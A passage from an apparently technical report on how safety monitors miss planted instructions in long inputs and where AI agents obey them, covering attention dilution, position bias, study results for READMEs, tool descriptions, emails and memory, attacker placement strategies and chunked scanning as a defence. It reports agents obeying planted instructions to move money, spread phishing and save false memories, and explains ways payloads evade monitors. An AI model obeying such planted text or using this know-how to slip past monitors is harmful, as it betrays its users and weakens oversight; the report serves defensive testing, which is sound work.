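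Tests on short inputs can't replace tests on long ones, even for choosing which monitors to examine more closely. In September 2026, *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested how well seven general-purpose models could spot leaked data in agents' sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of the models, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points of accuracy as the sessions grew. The other five stayed about level or improved by up to 9 points, and the short-session scores hadn't indicated which models would lose accuracy. The average accuracy of all seven declined smoothly with length, although no single model's did.

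## Why a monitor misses a short passage in a long input

The leading explanation for why guard models miss payloads in long inputs is dilution, in which the added text draws attention away from the payload until the payload no longer determines the verdict. Several experiments support this, but it accounts for only some of the misses.

### How filler takes attention from a payload

The formula for attention weights given earlier is the *softmax*, which weights each token in proportion to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score. Suppose that an input of *n* tokens contains a payload of *k* tokens, and that each payload token scores *g* points more than each token of filler. The payload's share of the attention is then

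share = *k* × e<sup>*g*</sup> / (*k* × e<sup>*g*</sup> + *n* − *k*)

Suppose a payload has 50 tokens that each score 3 points above the filler. Since e<sup>3</sup> is about 20, each payload token gets as much attention as about 20 filler tokens, and the whole payload gets as much as about 1,000. In a 250-token input, the other 200 tokens are filler, so the payload gets about 1,000/1,200 of the attention, or 83%. If the same payload, with the same scores, is in a 32,000-token input, there are 31,950 filler tokens and it gets only 3%.

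| Length of the input in tokens | 250 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload's share if it scores 3 above the filler | 83% | 34% | 11% | 3% |
| Payload's share if it scores 5 above the filler | 97% | 79% | 48% | 19% |

This simplified model has one attention head and only two scores. The share falls 27-fold in the first row and about fivefold in the second. In six guard models, Chen and colleagues measured 3.0- to 5.1-fold falls from the shortest inputs to the longest. Real guards average over many heads, some of which probably give harmful words a much larger advantage than 3 points.

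The payload in the example would need a lead of about 8 points instead of 3 to keep 83% of the attention at 32,000 tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, in general, the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same requirement. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies this spreading of attention as the reason models fail to find the right document among very many.

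A model could still avoid dilution by learning to give harmful text a large enough lead, since the lead it needs grows only logarithmically. It is unclear whether guard models have learned to do this from training texts that are mostly short.

### What LongGuard measured inside the guards

Filling the input with copies of the harmful passage lowered the guards' recall by 18 points, while filling it with Wikipedia text lowered recall by 51, so dilution with harmless text matters more than length. The comparison slightly favours the copies, because each one gives the guard another chance to detect the harm.

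Chen and colleagues then examined how the added text led the guard to miss the payload. As the input grew, attention shifted from the payload to the filler, while the share on the guard's own instructions changed little. When copies of the payload filled the input instead, attention to harmful text was higher in the longest inputs than in the shortest.

Before a guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", it calculates a score for each word. The *margin* is the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe", and the guard flags the input when the margin is positive. On harmful samples, the average margin shrank in all six guards as filler was added, and in several guards it fell below zero for many samples. With copies of the payload instead of filler, the margin stayed level or rose slightly in most guards. Attention therefore doesn't explain the 18 points lost with copies. Chen and colleagues suggest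 that some guards were near the limit of their input window or had to handle positions beyond those they were trained on.

Attention, margin and recall could all fall as the input gets longer without affecting one another. To check this, the researchers calculated *partial correlations* across the 48 combinations of six guards and eight lengths. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities move together after removing the effect of a third, here length.

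| Pair | Correlation | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the payload and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention to the payload and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These correlations fit the dilution account but don't prove causation, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The strongest follows almost by definition, because the sign of the margin determines the verdict. The other two may partly reflect differences between the guards. A better-trained guard could pay more attention to harmful text and also have higher recall for a separate reason, and six guards are too few to rule this out.

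In each guard, the 5% of attention heads that attended most to the payload accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention it received. The heads that most consistently favored the payload over the filler were mainly in the middle and later layers, and they did so at every length. Most of them also ranked highly in the general-purpose model from which the developers built the guard. Training a model as a guard seems to strengthen heads that already find relevant text, rather than create new ones.

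### What happened when the researchers intervened

Interventions give better evidence of causation than correlations do. In the controls described earlier, hiding the filler raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%, so the filler had been keeping the guards from recognizing many of the passages they missed. Showing only a little filler lowered recall to 24.0%, so a shorter input wasn't enough by itself.

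Hiding the filler removes its meaning as well as its effect on attention, so this result doesn't show that the filler caused the miss through attention. A guard might instead pass a long encyclopedia article with one harmful paragraph because it classifies the text as a whole.

The researchers tested attention more directly by multiplying the attention that the selected 5% of heads gave to the payload.

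| Attention to the payload multiplied by | Change in recall, selected heads | Change in recall, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 points | between −0.3 and −0.1 |
| 4 | +3.8 points | between −0.3 and −0.1 |
| 8 | +6.4 points | between −0.3 and −0.1 |

Recall rose with each step in all six guards, which is good evidence that these heads contribute to detection. However, the random heads are a weak comparison because they probably gave the payload so little attention to begin with that even an eightfold increase would leave it low. The test also used only harmful samples, so it can't show whether the same change would make guards flag more harmless passages.

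Even an eightfold increase recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler did. One possible reason is that the experiment changed attention only at the last token before the verdict. By then, earlier layers have already mixed information from the filler into the rest of the input, and changing attention at the last token can't undo that. The attention of these heads at that token doesn't explain most of the loss. Sharpening the heads can also serve as a remedy that doesn't require knowing where the payload is, as discussed under "Detecting injections from attention and internal activations".

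### Dilution in a simpler monitor

The cause is easier to isolate in a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. In the long test prompts, which ran up to about a million tokens, a harmful request came before, after or between whole code repositories.

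| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Probe with softmax attention | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Same probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring ten-token window | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, asked to classify the prompt | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |
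| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

Averaging over tokens dilutes the evidence of harm, since a few harmful tokens hardly change the mean of a million. Softmax attention helped only a little. But the probe that used the highest-scoring window caught nearly all the attacks in long inputs, even though it relied on the same model's activations and was also trained only on short prompts. The activations therefore still contained the evidence, and the other two probes lost it when they combined the tokens.

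A probe that ignores everything but the highest scores can raise false alarms, because a very long harmless prompt is likely to contain something that looks suspicious. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

Training on long prompts nearly eliminated the misses without changing the softmax. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, didn't miss a larger share of long attacks than of short ones. Training can therefore overcome dilution, at least for this kind of content. But a team can't assume that training has done so for its own monitor, since the smaller Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks.

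### Whether related filler hides a payload better

The softmax formula suggests that the kind of filler should matter as much as the amount. Filler that resembles the payload competes with it, while filler that scores far below it barely adds to the total. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, November 2026) found this when testing five small open models on finding a sentence that gave the secret code for a particular word, such as "river".

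Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code in at least 96% of cases, even at 32,000 tokens, when the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was other sentences about secret codes. Nearly all of that drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. Across 126,473 trials, the attention left on the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu didn't manipulate the attention, so this is also a correlation.

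Two of LongGuard's results seem to contradict this. Neutral encyclopedia text did great damage, and filler on the payload's topic did slightly less damage than random filler.

Differences between the two tasks could explain both results. Liu's question names the word to look for, so the right sentence stands out clearly from neutral filler. A guard has to look for any kind of harm, so a harmful passage probably stands out less. A rival code also leads the model to a wrong answer, whereas a passage about weapons near a request for a weapon helps the guard reach the right verdict, an effect Chen and colleagues call priming.

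Related filler may help less than it appears to, because Chen and colleagues report the effect of topic only on recall. If related text makes a guard more likely to flag everything, false alarms would rise too, and the guard would be no better at telling harmful passages from harmless ones.

A payload sometimes hides best among similar text. Pai's camouflaged instructions escaped detection because Pai rewrote them to sound like the document, whereas LongGuard changed the surrounding text and left the payload as it was. This evidence suggests that an attacker gains more from changing the payload than from changing the text around it.

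*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models did worse on long inputs even when the researchers blocked all attention to the filler. Liu reproduced the drop on exam questions, but found that blocking the filler can itself lower performance. In the secret code test at 32,000 tokens, blocking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower the score. Blocked text leaves a long gap in the numbering of positions, which models don't encounter in training. If hiding the filler left such gaps for LongGuard's guards, their recall of 70.2% may understate how well they recognize the payload alone.

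### Why models favour the ends of an input

Dilution predicts that a payload gets less attention as the input grows, wherever the payload is. It doesn't explain why many guards detected passages better at the ends of the input than in the middle. Research on *position bias*, a model's preference for some positions regardless of their content, suggests that the models' design and training both contribute.

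Most language models use *causal masking*, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this favours the start of the input, and more so in models with more layers. For example, if an input has three tokens and each attends equally to every token it can see, the last token is an equal mix of all three after one layer. In the second layer, the last token averages the three results from the first. The first token is part of all three, so its share of the last token grows from a third to 61%.

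*Residual connections* give the end of the input more influence. They add each token's previous state to what it has gathered from the other tokens, so the last token keeps much of its own information. If each layer keeps half of the old state, the middle token has the least influence.

| Influence on the last token's final state | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of equal attention | 33% | 33% | 33% |
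| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old state | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out this pattern for inputs of any length and confirmed it in untrained models with random weights. The pattern had the same overall shape in a trained Qwen2-0.5B. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, found similar profiles in ten trained models with up to 176 billion parameters. They add that the way many models encode position also favours recent tokens.

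Both studies measured how much each position in the input influences the output, not how often a model overlooks something. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between the two to future work, and their main tests used inputs of only 256 tokens.

Training affects whether the bias becomes a weakness. Wu and colleagues trained small networks and found that accuracy dipped in the middle only when the training data favoured both the first and the last position. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to begin with the first words, while models trained to recall only the latest words favoured the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the middle of the list worst, but the larger Llama 3.2 1B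 recalled nearly everything.

Salvatore and colleagues also examined *attention sinks*, which are tokens, usually the first, that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Disabling the layers with strong sinks removed the GPT-2 models' advantage in recalling the start of the list. It also lowered their recall of the rest, so the sinks affect more than recall of the beginning.

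These findings are consistent with newer models' results on question answering, where accuracy depends little on the answer's position in the input. The architecture creates a bias toward the beginning and end of the input, but suitable training can largely correct it. Guard models are trained on short texts, so their training may have done little to correct this bias.

The general theories don't account for everything guards do. One example is that guards favour only the start of a chatbot's answer. Chen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that guards learn to check both ends of a user's message for instructions but classify an answer mostly by its opening, where a chatbot tends to either refuse or comply. A built-in preference for recent text also doesn't explain why recall at the end of users' messages collapsed at the greatest length.

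## Testing where an agent obeys planted instructions

A monitor's blind spot is dangerous only if the target acts on text placed there. An *agent*, a model that works through a task by calling tools, collects much of its input while it works. Each call returns text, such as a file, a web page, a colleague's message or a calendar entry, and any of these can contain planted instructions. Each distinct source is a *surface*. A team needs to know which surfaces its agent reads, and which of those can get it to obey instructions the user never gave.

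### The same instruction on 36 surfaces

Guo, Liu and colleagues placed identical instructions on 36 surfaces and counted how often eight agents carried them out (*Where You Inject Matters*, October 2026). Their 30 tasks were long, to give each agent reason to visit many surfaces. The coding tasks combined two to five programming jobs in one repository. The tool-use tasks combined six to eight errands involving, for example, email, travel bookings and a bank account. In the workflow tasks, the agent used GitHub, Slack, the wiki Confluence and the issue tracker Jira.

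A script checked whether the agent had achieved each of 24 harmful goals, such as transferring money or deleting a file. An attempt counted only if the payload appeared word for word in what the agent had retrieved, so the rates exclude attempts in which the agent never opened the file.

GPT-5.4 obeyed instructions in documentation (a README or TODO file) 2.6 times as often as the same instructions in code or data files.

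| Where the instruction was | List every file for later collection | Add an unsafe database query | Copy the system's account file | Average of all seven goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 26% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 18% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 10% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 6% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the first two goals. GPT-5.4 rarely pursued the others, whichever file contained the instruction. For one of them the difference was reversed, as GPT-5.4 wrote a discriminatory selection function in 10% of cases when the instruction was in a code file and never when it was in the README.

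Documentation often contains real instructions for whoever works on a project, so it makes sense for an agent to take it seriously. The test may also have encouraged this, because every coding task began with the user asking the agent to look around the project and skim the relevant files, including any documentation. That request could have given the README some of the user's authority. Guo and colleagues call the pattern a "trust region effect", but they measured only the models' behaviour, not anything inside them that corresponds to trust.

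Obedience also varied between other surfaces. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o obeyed 55% to 64% of instructions on web pages and in reviews, depending on the group of goals, and 19% to 36% of those in emails. In the workflow tasks, GPT-5.4 spread a phishing notice in 23% of cases when the notice came from a GitHub comment, 17% when it came from Slack, 9% when it came from Confluence and none when it came from Jira.

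Tool descriptions were far more dangerous than any of these. When the instruction was in the description of the tool that runs commands, GPT-5.4 obeyed at least 97% of the time for five of the seven coding goals. Teams that connect their agents to other people's tools should therefore test the tool descriptions as well as the tool outputs.

The choice of model mattered even more than the surface.

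| Agent's model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

The models were also vulnerable on different surfaces, so a ranking of surfaces made with one model is a poor guide to another. In the tool-use tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries, while GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews. In the coding tasks, Gemini opened code and data files in 77% to 88% of its runs, but opened the README and TODO files in under 5%. When it did read the README and TODO files, it often obeyed the instructions planted there, but there were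 too few such cases to give a reliable rate.

### Ignoring and refusing

Guo and colleagues sorted the failures of two models in the tool-use tasks and found that most of the failed payloads failed because the agent ignored them.

| Outcome of a failed payload | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neither acted on it nor mentioned it as a problem | 81.3% | 66.8% |
| Agent flagged or rejected it | 0.7% | 33.2% |
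| Agent tried to carry it out and failed | 18.0% | 0% |

The operator learns that someone has planted an instruction if the agent refuses it, but has nothing to investigate if the agent says nothing. When the agent says nothing, the test also can't show whether it recognized the instruction as irrelevant to its task or overlooked it and could obey the same words elsewhere.

GPT-4o's failed attempts shouldn't count as resistance at all. An equally obedient but more capable model would have succeeded in some of those cases.

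### Why studies disagree about the best position

Guo and colleagues also put each payload at the start, middle or end of its surface. The end worked best in all three settings, but by a large margin only in tool use. They suggest that text at the end of a tool's output has more influence because it is closest to the agent's next action.

The order in which an agent reads its surfaces seems to matter little. The researchers had GPT-5.4 read the four workflow surfaces in all 24 orders, over 1,440 runs. It obeyed 6.8% of payloads on the surface it read first and 4.9% on the last, a difference well within the margin of error. This fits their explanation, because an agent can act right after reading each surface, whatever the order.

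In *LongPIBench*, the test of planted instructions in long documents, the instructions worked better in the middle and at the end. The model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, received each document in a single call and had no tools. A third study, *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a document could make an assistant save a false fact about the user to its long-term memory, where it might influence later conversations. This worked better when the planted text was inside the document than when it was at either end. The table gives the results for false preferences, beliefs and personal details.

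| Test and target | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-5.4 (Guo and colleagues) | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workflow, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Code review, Llama 3.1 8B (Liu and colleagues) | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Email summary, Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Paper review, Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
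| False memory, Kimi K2.6 (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 6% | 58% | 3% |
| False memory, GPT-5.5 | 3% | 8% | 4% |

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, only the code review gap is far outside the margin of error. Each position also held a different kind of text. In papers, for example, the start was the introduction, the middle was the methodology and the end was the conclusion. In CVs, they were the education section, the work history and a footnote. A model may give these sections different weight wherever they appear.

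The more specific explanation for the memory results is that Pulipaka and colleagues ran their position test with a defence switched on and a payload adapted to it. The defence marked the document as untrusted and reminded the model not to save memories from it. Kimi K2.6 saved the false memory in 53% to 61% of cases when the payload was inside the document, but in only 3% when the payload came after it.

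Without the defence, a payload after the document succeeded in 95.0% of cases on Kimi K2.6 and 99.8% on GPT-5.5. In a separate test of six open models, apparently also without the defence, payloads succeeded 35% of the time at the end and 32% at random places in the document. So the weakness to payloads inside the document probably comes from this defence and the payload adapted to it, and isn't good evidence that models generally attend more to the inside of a document.

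A team could overestimate such a defence by testing payloads in only one position. In the study's main tests, the payload came after the document, and the defence held the adapted attack's success rate to 3.2% on Kimi K2.6. The same kind of payload placed inside the document defeated the defence more than half the time.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, found that harmful requests were most effective at the start of a prompt. They combined requests from a standard set of 80 with harmless text on a related topic. With the request at the start, adding the harmless text raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 23.7% to 58.8%. When they varied the request's position in a prompt of about 20,000 tokens, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B produced harmful answers more often when the request came first than when it came last. The same was true of a browsing agent running on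 GPT-4o.

Qwen2.5-7B refused least often when the request was in the middle, but it also produced the fewest harmful answers there. It seems to have overlooked the request, so its safety training was not triggered. Counting only refusals would make the middle look like the best place for an attacker to put a request.

In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the harmful request came from the user and didn't compete with any other task. The attack succeeded if a separate classifier judged that the model's answer fulfilled the request. A planted instruction, by contrast, has to distract the model from the user's task, and it often asks for something that looks ordinary, such as approving a code change.

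If text close to the answer influences a model more, the model would be more likely to carry out an ordinary-looking instruction there and more likely to refuse an obviously harmful one. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that their result comes from safety training, which usually shows the model a harmful request followed immediately by a refusal. None of the studies tested this directly.

They recommend that applications put the user's request after any long text. That may help against users who ask for harmful content, but their experiments don't show whether it helps against instructions planted in the text.

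### Payloads the agent never reaches

An agent can also avoid a payload by finishing its task before reading it. In May 2026, Rashidi tested this in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* with 20 scenarios, each designed around a sequence of three tools. Rashidi put the payload in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. GPT-4o-mini obeyed 60% of payloads in the first output, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and none in the fourth or fifth.

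Rashidi also reports how many calls the agent made, so readers can roughly calculate how often it obeyed once it had seen the payload.

| Output with the payload | Runs that got that far, of 20 | Runs that obeyed | Share of those that got that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the drop from the first output to the second happened because GPT-4o-mini answered the user after one tool call. The numbers are too small to show whether the model also became more resistant at later outputs. No scenario needed a fourth or fifth tool, so the zeros at those positions are weak evidence about agents that make longer sequences of calls.

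Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the payload, but often it never saw it. Even when the payload was in the first tool output, the model called no tools in nine of the 20 scenarios. It saw the payload and resisted in only the other 11, which is compatible with a true obedience rate as high as about 26%.

Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first tool output would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks. That figure depends on the test having placed equal numbers of payloads at every depth. An attacker who knew about the cleaning would put the payload in the second output instead.

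The length of the job can also affect whether an agent obeys a payload it has read. In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 obeyed 23.8% of the payloads it read during single jobs and 10.7% of those it read during sequences of four or five jobs.

On web pages, the user's question largely determines what the agent reads. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) built attacks into copies of six popular websites and counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked through to an outside site. Across six models from 2025, the attacks succeeded in 25% of cases, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

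One experiment used a copy of LinkedIn to test planted instructions in four locations with three open models: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick. The user wanted to know whether a candidate could legally work in the EU.

| Location of the payload | User asked the agent to check the profile | User asked the agent to check the profile's "About" section |
|---|---|---|
| Random post in the feed | 4% | 1% |
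| Candidate's own post in the feed | 9% | 7% |
| Recommendations on the profile | 29% | 20% |
| "About" section of the profile | 52% | 59% |

The "About" section is a natural place to look for the answer. Korgul and colleagues didn't separately count cases where the agent never read the payload, so some of the difference probably reflects what the agent read rather than what it was willing to obey. Their payloads also replaced the existing text, which in the "About" section may have removed the answer the agent was looking for and given it a reason to follow the link.

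The form of a payload can matter as much as its location. On a copy of Gmail, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked in 66% of cases when the payload came with a button and in 9% when it came with a text link. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each clicked in 46% of cases with a button and 6% with a link. A team that tests its browsing agent only with links could badly underestimate the risk.

### Measuring the monitor and the target together

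The following example combines a monitor's misses with a target's obedience. It uses GPT-4o's obedience rates from the tool-use tests and assumes that the monitor misses 20% of payloads at the start or end of a surface and 50% in the middle. These miss rates are invented, but many guard models do miss more in the middle of long inputs.

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target obeys the payload | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
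| Monitor misses the payload (invented) | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Both happen | 8% | 20% | 10% |

In this example the middle is twice as dangerous as the end, even though the target is most likely to obey at the end. A team that tested only the target would therefore concentrate on the end. Improving the monitor until it missed only 20% in the middle would reduce the risk there to 8%, and the end would become the weakest place.

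Multiplying the two rates assumes that, at each position, the target is as likely to obey the payloads the monitor misses as those it catches. This could easily be false. In Pai's test of payloads that imitate a document's style, Gemini 2.0 Flash was both less likely to detect camouflaged payloads than blatant ones and more likely to follow them.

Suppose half the payloads in the middle are camouflaged and half are blatant. The monitor misses 90% of the camouflaged ones and 10% of the blatant ones, which still averages 50%. If the target obeys 60% of the camouflaged payloads and 20% of the blatant ones, its average is still 40%. The share of attacks that succeed undetected is then

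½ × 0.9 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28

or 28% instead of 20%. If the target instead obeys 20% of the camouflaged payloads and 60% of the blatant ones, the result is 12%. In the extreme, average rates of 50% and 40% are compatible with anything from no undetected successes to 40%.

The remedy is to give both models the same payloads and count the cases where the monitor misses the payload and the target obeys it. None of the position tests above did this.

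The result also has to account for how often the agent reads the surface. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, opened the documentation files in at most 5% of runs. At 5%, a 20% risk per reading becomes a 1% risk per task.

### How well an attacker can choose the place

Choosing a good surface can help an attacker considerably, at least against an older model. Guo and colleagues ranked types of surface by how often GPT-4o had obeyed instructions there in one set of tasks, then tried the same payloads on new tasks. Moving a payload from a random surface to the highest-ranked one available raised the success rate from 38.8% to 77.1%. When the harmful goals were new, the rate rose less, from 25.6% to 34.7%.

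GPT-5.4 was not consistently better than this simple ranking at choosing where to put a fixed payload. In the tool-use cases, its first choice succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for the ranking. The two did about equally well in coding, and GPT-5.4 did better in the workflow tasks for some numbers of attempts.

The researchers also trained models to attack GPT-4o. Some were trained both to write the payload and to choose where to put it, while others were trained only to write it. On harmful goals not seen in training, the first group succeeded 21 to 25 percentage points more often than the second. On unseen user tasks, the gain ranged from 5 to 48 points. But the writing-only attackers did about as well as the first group when the researchers overrode their choice of place and used the ranking instead.

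| Unseen harmful goals, four versions of the training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained to write, chose its own place | 8–37% |
| Trained to write, place taken from the ranking | 30–63% |
| Trained to write and to choose a place | 33–61% |

An attacker can therefore exploit placement fairly systematically without sophisticated training, given access to a similar agent and enough trials to learn which surfaces work. The tests covered only tool-use tasks. They used only 24 to 30 combinations of task and goal that the attackers hadn't seen, so small differences between the methods mean little.

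Placement alone did not make GPT-5.4, a more resistant model, obey planted instructions. Three standard payloads failed in all 30 test cases, even in the places that a trained attacker had chosen. The attacker's own payloads succeeded there in 33.3% of cases, although it had trained only against GPT-4o. The agent had read the payload every time, so the difference came from the wording. The near-zero rates for newer models in the earlier table may therefore apply only to the fixed wording used there.

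Access also limits where an attacker can plant instructions. Anyone can send an email or post a review, but changing a company's README normally requires permission or an accepted contribution. A surface that the agent obeys less often can still be the greater risk if strangers can write to it.

### Running the test on a product

Published attack success rates can't replace a test of the finished product, because the software around a model can greatly change its behaviour. Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 100 cases in three configurations, modelled on different companies' assistants. The configurations differed in their system prompts, how they presented documents and how the model saved memories. The same kind of attack succeeded in 97% of cases in the ChatGPT-style configuration, 3% in the Claude-style one and 1% in the Gemini-style one.

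A team can test its own agent in a sandbox, with dummy tools that record each action without performing it.

1. List every surface the agent reads, including tool descriptions, and use the logs to find how often it opens each one. Note who can write there.
2. Place the same instruction at the start, middle and end of each surface. Use both blatant wording and wording that resembles the surrounding text.
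3. Include several goals, from mild to severe. GPT-5.4's obedience to a README ranged from 86% to zero depending on the goal, so a test with one harmless request could mislead in either direction.
4. Record whether the agent never read the payload, ignored it, refused it, tried and failed, or succeeded. Run the monitor on the same input and save its verdict with the result.
5. Run each task without a payload too. Llama 3.1 8B approved 13% of the code changes in *LongPIBench* without any instruction to do so.

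A team needs many runs before it can conclude that an agent rarely obeys planted instructions. If the agent obeys none of 100 payloads, its true rate could still be about 3%, and an attacker who can send thousands of emails needs only one to work. The team also has to repeat the test at every position for each defence it adds, because the defence that protected Kimi K2.6 from payloads after a document failed against payloads inside the document.

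## Scanning long inputs in parts

If a monitor misses payloads in long inputs, a team can split each input into parts of a few hundred words, run the monitor on each part, and flag the whole input if the monitor flags any part. Each part contains little harmless text to dilute a payload. The method doesn't require access to the monitor's internals, so it also works with a monitor that a team can only use through another company's service.

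Chen and colleagues tested this in *LongGuard* on six guard models, using parts of 64 to 512 words that didn't overlap. They scored the results with F1, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. On inputs of 32,768 words, the average F1 score was 40 out of 100 when the guards read the whole input and 78 when they read 256-word parts. On inputs of 256 words, every part size scored about a point lower than a single reading.

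### What the higher score costs

The table shows the six guards' averages at 32,768 words. The recall figures for split inputs are approximate because they are inferred from the F1 scores and false alarm rates.

| Size of each part | Number of parts | F1 | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 1 | 40 | 16% | 29% |
| 512 words | 64 | 78 | 35% | 79% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78 | 45% | 85% |
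| 128 words | 256 | 77 | 58% | 90% |
| 64 words | 512 | 76 | 75% | 95% |

Splitting the inputs let the guards find most of the passages they had missed, but with 256-word parts they also flagged nearly half of the harmless inputs. The F1 score does not make these false positives obvious because 58% of the test inputs were harmful, so a monitor that flagged every input would score 73.

### Routing by length

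Splitting helps with long inputs but not short ones, so Chen and colleagues used an input's length to choose whether to split it and how large to make the parts. For each guard, they tested every part size, as well as no splitting, on 70% of their passages. They recorded which option gave the best F1 score at each of eight lengths, separately for messages to a chatbot and for its answers.

In use, the guard first checks the whole input. If it flags the input, the software accepts that verdict. Otherwise, the software looks up the recorded choice for that length and type of text, and either accepts the "safe" verdict or splits the input and checks the parts.

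On the other 30% of the passages, across all lengths, routing raised the average F1 score from 65 to 82, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 17% to 29%. Guards that already handled long inputs well gained little. Llama Guard 3 rose from 50 to 77, but PolyGuard rose only from 81 to 83, and its score fell slightly on two other test sets of long chatbot answers. Most of the average gain came from splitting rather than routing, since using the best single setting at every length scored 80. A team could therefore start with one part size and add routing later.

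These rates look worse when payloads are rare. If, as before, five of 10,000 incoming files carry a payload, routing would catch one or two more of them and flag about 1,250 more harmless files. The number of extra false flags could be lower on a real archive, which would probably have fewer harmless passages that sound dangerous. It could also be higher, because nobody has screened the archive's text as the researchers screened their filler.

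### How false alarms add up

If a monitor wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless parts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless document of *N* parts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

A document of 32,768 words has 128 parts of 256 words. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless parts, it wrongly flags 12% of such documents, and at 1% of parts it wrongly flags 72%. To keep the document rate at 1%, it can flag only about 0.008% of harmless parts, or one in 12,700. Confirming a rate that low would take about 38,000 harmless parts without a false alarm. A threshold that works for short documents can therefore be useless for long ones. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own injection detector needs a threshold adjusted to the length of the text.

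Errors are rarely independent, though. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), a small version of Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 21% of 2,386 harmless documents about security, which often quote attacks. If a few documents like these cause most of the false alarms, fewer documents are wrongly flagged than if errors were independent. When a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of parts, the share of 128-part documents it wrongly flags can range from 0.1%, if the errors fill every part of a few documents, to 12.8%, if no document has more than one error.

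LongGuard's false alarms also grew more slowly than the formula predicts. With 256-word parts, they rose from 14% for inputs of one part to 21% for inputs of four. If every further part had independently added the same risk as those three, the rate would have reached 97% for inputs of 128 parts, but the measured rate was 45%. One reason is that the measured rate is an average over guards with very different rates. A team should measure false alarms on whole documents from its own files instead of calculating them from the rate per part.

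### Computing cost, boundaries and lost context

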